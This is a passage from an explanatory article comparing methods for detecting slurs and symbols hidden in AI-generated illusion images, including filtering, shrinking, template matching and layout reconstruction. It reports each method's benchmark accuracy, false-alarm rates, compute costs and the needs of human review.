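Qu and colleagues tried simple operations on their hidden hate images, including blurring, shrinking, edge detection and changes of contrast. Blurring followed by histogram equalization worked best. Equalization replaces each brightness value with the share of pixels that are no brighter. For example, blurring might remove the texture of a street scene and leave half of the pixels, those in the letters, at a brightness of 0.45 and the rest at 0.55. Equalization changes these values to 0.5 and 1, increasing the difference from 0.1 to 0.5.

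With this treatment, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%. The rate for Q16, the open-source classifier that had done best on untreated pictures, rose from 21% to 82%. These rates cover only hateful pictures. Without the treatment, Q16 also flagged 17% of pictures hiding harmless digits. Qu and colleagues give no rate for harmless pictures after treatment, so part of the gain may come from the classifier flagging more pictures of every kind.

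Most of the improvement probably comes from the blur. When Liu and colleagues tested both versions on a new set of pictures, a VLM named 59.8% of the hidden words after blurring alone and 56.3% after blurring and equalization. Blurring can also destroy small text. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B read 97.1% of small plain characters on a white background, but only 10.0% after blurring and equalization.

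*SemVink* instead shrinks the picture to between 32 and 128 pixels, which removes most of the scene's texture. The paper reports that eleven VLMs then recognized 91 to 100% of the hidden words and objects in its benchmark, HC-Bench. The right size depends on the hidden figure, because shrinking the picture too much merges the strokes of a letter and shrinking it too little keeps the texture. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test, the best width was 40 pixels for objects and 85 for words. A moderation system cannot choose the best size for each upload because what is hidden is not known in advance.

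### Filtering at several scales

Tu and colleagues avoid this choice by giving the model several versions of the picture at once. Their method, SMSP, splits a picture of height H and width W into patterns that repeat u times across it and v times down it, and keeps a pattern only if

√(u² + v²) ≤ λ · min(H, W) / 2

On a picture 1,000 pixels wide and high, a filter with λ = 0.012 keeps patterns of up to 0.012 × 500 = 6 cycles across the picture, and one with λ = 0.05 keeps up to 25. A third filter uses their geometric mean, √(0.012 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0245, and keeps up to 12. The strongest filter, λ = 0.012, therefore removes letter strokes that repeat eight times across the picture, while the other two keep them. Only the weakest, λ = 0.05, keeps strokes that repeat 20 times.

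SMSP then shrinks the three filtered pictures to 100, 200 and 400 pixels, places each on a white background of the original size, and gives them to the model with the original. On Tu and colleagues' benchmark of hidden characters, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 13.0% to 84.0%. The gain was smaller for several commercial models. In realistic scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 77.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.6%, GPT-5.2 50.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.9%, all up from about 5% or less without SMSP.

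The model needs all three filtered versions. With the original and only the most strongly filtered version, Qwen3-VL-8B read 76.1% of the large characters and 47.0% of the small ones. With only the most weakly filtered version instead, it read 15.1% and 88.0%. The model also needs the original to answer ordinary questions about pictures. SMSP changed its scores on three standard tests of such questions by at most 3 percentage points, but without the original, one score fell from 47.5% to 5.0%.

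Tu and colleagues also tested pictures with harmful hidden patterns. SMSP raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on these from 4.3% to 71.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70.2%, but GPT-5.2 reached only 27.0%. The same version of GPT-5.2 named 69.1% of the harmless figures in another benchmark. It may therefore have recognized some slurs and symbols that it refused to name, which would matter to a platform that relied on its descriptions.

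### Comparing pictures with a library of symbols

A platform already has lists of slurs and symbols that it wants to remove, so it may not need a description of the hidden content. Qu and colleagues' best retrained classifier compares each picture with just two learned lists of numbers, one for hateful pictures and one for harmless ones. It reached 93.8% accuracy on a test set of only about 600 pictures, half of them hateful. It caught 94.7% of the hateful pictures, and 93.1% of the pictures it flagged were hateful, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones.

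Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, compare each picture with stored examples of particular messages, which they call templates. Their system, Adaptive View Retrieval, makes seven views of the picture: the original, one with higher contrast, one that shows edges, one that is heavily blurred, and three that separate a foreground from its background. It treats every template the same way. A CLIP encoder turns each view into an embedding, and small trained networks adjust the embeddings for the comparison. The score for picture x and template j is

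S_j(x) = τ · Σₖ αₖ(x) · cos( zₖ(x), zₖ(j) )

Here zₖ is the adjusted embedding of view k, and τ is a learned scaling factor. The weights αₖ add up to 1, and another small network sets them for each picture. Suppose there are two views and two templates. The blurred view has a similarity of 0.7 to template A and 0.4 to template B, and the foreground view has similarities of 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, B scores higher, at 0.65 to A's 0.50. If the network gives the blurred view a weight of 0.8, A scores higher, at 0.62 to B's 0.50.

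Chen and Soydaner measure success by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures flagged and the share of harmless ones cleared. A system that flagged every picture would score 50%. Fixed filters without training scored about 60% at most, which could mean catching 82% of the hateful pictures while wrongly flagging 62% of the harmless ones. The full system scored 93.2%, compared with 79.5% using only the original view and 89.1% using seven equally weighted views. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra views. The benefit of adjustable weights is less certain because the full system's score varied by about 3 points between training runs.

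### Reconstructing the layout

ControlTrace, a method by Liu and colleagues, tries to recover the black-and-white layout that ControlNet used to make a picture. They generated 12,000 pictures from known layouts and trained a small network on 9,600 of them to predict the layout from the picture. The network is a U-Net, which reduces the picture to a coarse summary and then enlarges it again, using direct connections that bypass the summary to preserve fine boundaries. A VLM then names what the recovered layout shows.

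If c is the true layout, ĝ the predicted one and N the number of pixels, the main part of the training penalty is

(1/N) · Σᵢ | ĝᵢ − cᵢ | + 1 − cos(ĝ, c)

For a two-pixel layout with values 1 and 0, a prediction of 0.5 and 0 has the right pattern but is too faint, so the cosine part of the penalty is zero and the first part is 0.25. Two smaller terms penalize errors at the edges of shapes. The choice of target mattered far more than these terms did. When Liu and colleagues trained the same network to produce a version of the scene with a more obvious figure instead of the layout, accuracy on faint outlines fell from 45.4% to 13.3%.

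To compare the methods, they built FreqBlind, a benchmark of 6,000 pictures. It hides 50 outlines of animals and objects and 50 four-letter strings, half of them real words, in 20 scenes each, with weak, medium and strong control by the layout. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered without a list of options:

| Method | Outlines, all strengths | Outlines, weak control | Words, all strengths | Words, weak control |
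|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Shrinking, as in *SemVink* | 19.4% | 2.8% | 53.6% | 9.1% |
| Blurring and equalization | 29.5% | 10.1% | 56.3% | 13.1% |
| SMSP | 33.3% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 17.6% |
| Seven views, most frequent answer | 19.4% | 2.9% | 23.0% | 0.6% |
| ControlTrace | 60.2% | 45.4% | 61.6% | 28.3% |

ControlTrace is clearly the best method for outlines, but not for words. Under strong control, the VLM read 92.3% of the words with SMSP and 81.5% with ControlTrace. Part of the remaining error comes from the VLM, which named only 78.0% of the outlines and 80.0% of the words even when given the true layouts. The seven-view row uses Chen and Soydaner's views but not their templates or learned weights, so it does not measure the performance of their full system.

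### Why the scores disagree

Shrinking the images scores close to 100% on HC-Bench but only 19.4% on FreqBlind's outline pictures. Weaker control in FreqBlind explains little of the gap. When Liu and colleagues made more outline pictures with the same range of control as HC-Bench, the model still named only 9.4 to 18.2% of them after shrinking.

Some of the difference probably comes from *SemVink*'s hints, the follow-up questions that named the correct word or figure. The paper reports separate scores with and without hints for full-size pictures, but only one score for shrunken pictures. Its description of the experiment includes the hints, so that one score may count a "yes" to a question that contained the answer. Models seldom agreed with the hints when the pictures were full size, but a tiny, blurred picture contains less evidence against a suggestion.

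*SemVink* also scored answers more generously than Liu and colleagues, who gave no hints and whose model did far worse on HC-Bench itself. A platform should therefore not expect 100% accuracy from shrinking images alone. Chen and Soydaner found that shrinking lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on HC-Bench from 17.0% to 2.7%.

Chen and Soydaner report that their seven views raised the same small model's accuracy to 98.2%. They counted a picture as solved if the model gave a valid answer for any of the seven views. On FreqBlind's outlines, this rule would give an accuracy of 45.1%, while scoring only the most frequent of the seven answers would give 19.4%. A moderation system has no answer key for picking the right one of seven answers. Chen and Soydaner also say that they followed *SemVink*'s protocol. If that included the hints, a model that agreed with 40% of them at random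 would succeed at least once in seven tries 97% of the time.

Some of FreqBlind's faintest figures may be invisible to people as well, and missing those would do little harm. Liu and colleagues report no human scores, and *SemVink* avoided control as weak as FreqBlind's lowest level because people could not see the figures in its pictures at that strength. The comparison also favors ControlTrace, because its training pictures came from the same ControlNet as the test pictures, and Liu and colleagues used FreqBlind results to choose among versions of it.

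The method does much worse on some other generators. Liu and colleagues tested it without retraining on five combinations of Stable Diffusion and ControlNets made for QR codes or similar patterns. It beat SMSP on outlines in three of them, including the one it was trained on. In the worst case, its accuracy on outlines was 4.8%, compared with 22.6% for SMSP and 5.2% for the untreated pictures. Accuracy was still only 6.3% at the highest level of control, where the hidden figure is strongest. The network had apparently learned the traces that one ControlNet leaves in a picture rather than a general way to find large shapes.

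### From test scores to uploads

Chen and Soydaner report that, in their main test, Adaptive View Retrieval caught 95.9% of the hateful pictures and cleared 90.6% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 93.2%.

Nobody has measured how many uploads contain hidden hate. Suppose 1 in 10,000 does. Among a million pictures, 100 would be hateful, and the system would catch about 96 of them. It would also wrongly flag 9.4% of the other 999,900, or about 94,000 pictures, so only about one in 980 flagged pictures would be hateful. Even if hidden hate were ten times as common, only about one in 100 flagged pictures would be hateful.

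The false alarm rate could be much lower in practice, because the harmless pictures in the test all contained hidden digits, which resemble hidden slurs and symbols far more than an ordinary photograph does. Chen and Soydaner did not test the system on ordinary photographs. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on them, but a system trained only on pictures with hidden content might also respond unpredictably to pictures without any. Even for hidden digits, the rate is uncertain. Chen and Soydaner report 17 false alarms, which at their stated rate corresponds to about 180 harmless pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 15%.

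Liu and colleagues did test ordinary photographs, 10,000 of them, with a question that allowed the answer "none". They compared the results with those for 1,000 faint hidden outlines:

| Method | Hidden outlines named correctly | Hidden outlines where the model reported anything | Photographs where the model reported anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, as in *SemVink* | 0.7% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
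| SMSP | 3.9% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| Seven views, most frequent answer | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| ControlTrace | 36.3% | 61.5% | 5.3% |

With shrinking, the model reported a hidden figure three times as often in ordinary photographs as in pictures that had one. With SMSP, the two rates were about equal. So, at least for outlines this faint, a report from either method was not evidence of hidden content. With the seven views, false alarms were rare only because the model almost always answered "none". Only ControlTrace separated the two groups well, and its 5.3% false-alarm rate would still mean about 53,000 false reports per million ordinary photographs. Most of these would presumably name a harmless animal or object, so a platform that acted only on reports of known hate symbols would have far fewer to check.

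#### Screening in two stages

A platform could first check whether an image contains a hidden figure and only then try to identify it. ControlTrace's recovered layouts offer a simple way to make the first check, because an ordinary photograph usually produces a nearly blank layout, while a hidden figure produces clear edges. When Liu and colleagues measured the average strength of these edges, a randomly chosen picture with a hidden outline had stronger edges than a randomly chosen photograph 98.95% of the time.

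They did not set a threshold. If one kept 80% of the pictures with hidden figures and 1% of the rest, about 10,000 ordinary pictures and 80 hateful ones from the million uploads would reach the second stage. If Adaptive View Retrieval performed there as it did in its test, it would flag about 940 of the ordinary pictures and 77 of the hateful ones. One flagged picture in 13 would then be hateful instead of one in 980, but 19 more hateful pictures would be missed. The calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both might mistake the same photograph for a hidden symbol, which would leave more false alarms.

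The screen would also wrongly flag some harmless art made with the same technique. Suppose that 1 upload in 1,000 is a harmless picture with a hidden figure, such as a decorative QR code or a company's name in a landscape. In a million uploads, even a perfect first stage would pass all 1,000 of these pictures to the second, which would wrongly flag 94 of them. Automatic removal would then delete those 94 along with the 96 hateful pictures the screen caught. Edge strength was also less effective at separating hidden outlines from pictures built on meaningless patterns such as checkerboards and spirals (80.7%), a group that includes the popular spiral villages.

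### Costs and human review

Liu and colleagues timed the methods on one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, with one picture at a time. The last column scales their times up to a million pictures:

| Method | Time per picture | Chip time per million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 138.6 ms | 39 hours |
| Shrinking, as in *SemVink* | 83.5 ms | 23 hours |
| ControlTrace | 146.0 ms | 41 hours |
| SMSP | 373.8 ms | 104 hours |
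| Seven views, each with its own question | 1,125.8 ms | 313 hours |

Shrinking saves time because a small picture produces few visual tokens. Tu and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown from SMSP on their own system, from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds per picture, although the model processed nearly three times as many tokens. Chen and Soydaner's full system probably needs much less computation than the method in the last row, since it runs a small CLIP encoder seven times and no language model.

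The VLM accounts for most of ControlTrace's running time. Recovering the layout takes only 12.6 milliseconds per picture, or 3.5 hours per million. If the VLM then ran only on the 1% of pictures with strong edges, processing a million pictures would take about 4 hours instead of 41. A large platform could reduce this further by processing several pictures at once.

Reviewers' time would probably cost more. If a reviewer needs ten seconds for each flagged picture, the 94,000 false alarms from a single stage would take about 260 hours, and the roughly 1,000 flags from two stages would take less than three. Reviewers would also need more than the original picture, because the hidden figure may be hard to see in it. Chen and Soydaner's system can show which view it relied on most and which template it matched, and ControlTrace can show the recovered layout. But these aids can mislead. In one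 example from Liu and colleagues, the network recovered a hidden snake as a different shape, and they warn that recovered content needs independent verification. A reviewer who sees a suggested symbol next to a picture of clouds may also start to see it in the clouds.

Review also has to settle what no recovery method can, such as whether someone meant an Iron Cross as a hate symbol.

### New symbols and makers who adapt

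Chen and Soydaner say a platform can keep up with new symbols by adding templates to the library, without retraining the system. But a separate trained part of the system decides whether a picture is harmful, and it doesn't use the matched template. A new template would therefore help the system name a new symbol but might not make it flag the picture. A platform could instead flag every picture whose best match is a banned symbol, but the 93.2% figure would not apply to that rule.

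They tested the system on messages that were not in its training data, which is a harder test than the one Qu and colleagues gave their retrained classifier. However, the 39 symbol pictures in the collection show only 18 kinds of symbol, so a swastika in the test may have closely resembled one in the training data. Accuracy fell when the researchers held back whole families of symbols from training, though they don't say by how much. The system also cannot find a slur that is not in its library. SMSP and ControlTrace do not need a library, since a VLM describes whatever they reveal.

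Most of the hateful pictures that Adaptive View Retrieval missed contained faint symbols. In one case, it misclassified such a symbol as a digit and cleared the picture. People who want to avoid detection could make their symbols fainter, but fewer viewers would then notice the message.

They could also add computed pixel changes like those that fool classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested this against ControlTrace with full access to its network. Changes of up to 8 brightness steps reduced its accuracy on faint outlines from 43.3% to 9.0%, and saving the pictures as JPEGs afterward did not restore it. Ordinary compression, noise and shrinking had changed its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Anyone can attempt such an attack, because the researchers have published the trained network. They justify publishing it by saying that the technique for hiding messages is already public and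 cheap.

The changes did much less damage to SMSP, which they were not computed to defeat. On hidden words at all three strengths, accuracy after the attack was 19.6% for ControlTrace and 59.0% for SMSP, only slightly below SMSP's normal level. Running both methods would therefore make evasion harder. An attacker could try to compute changes that defeat both, but nobody has tested whether such changes would leave the figure readable to people.
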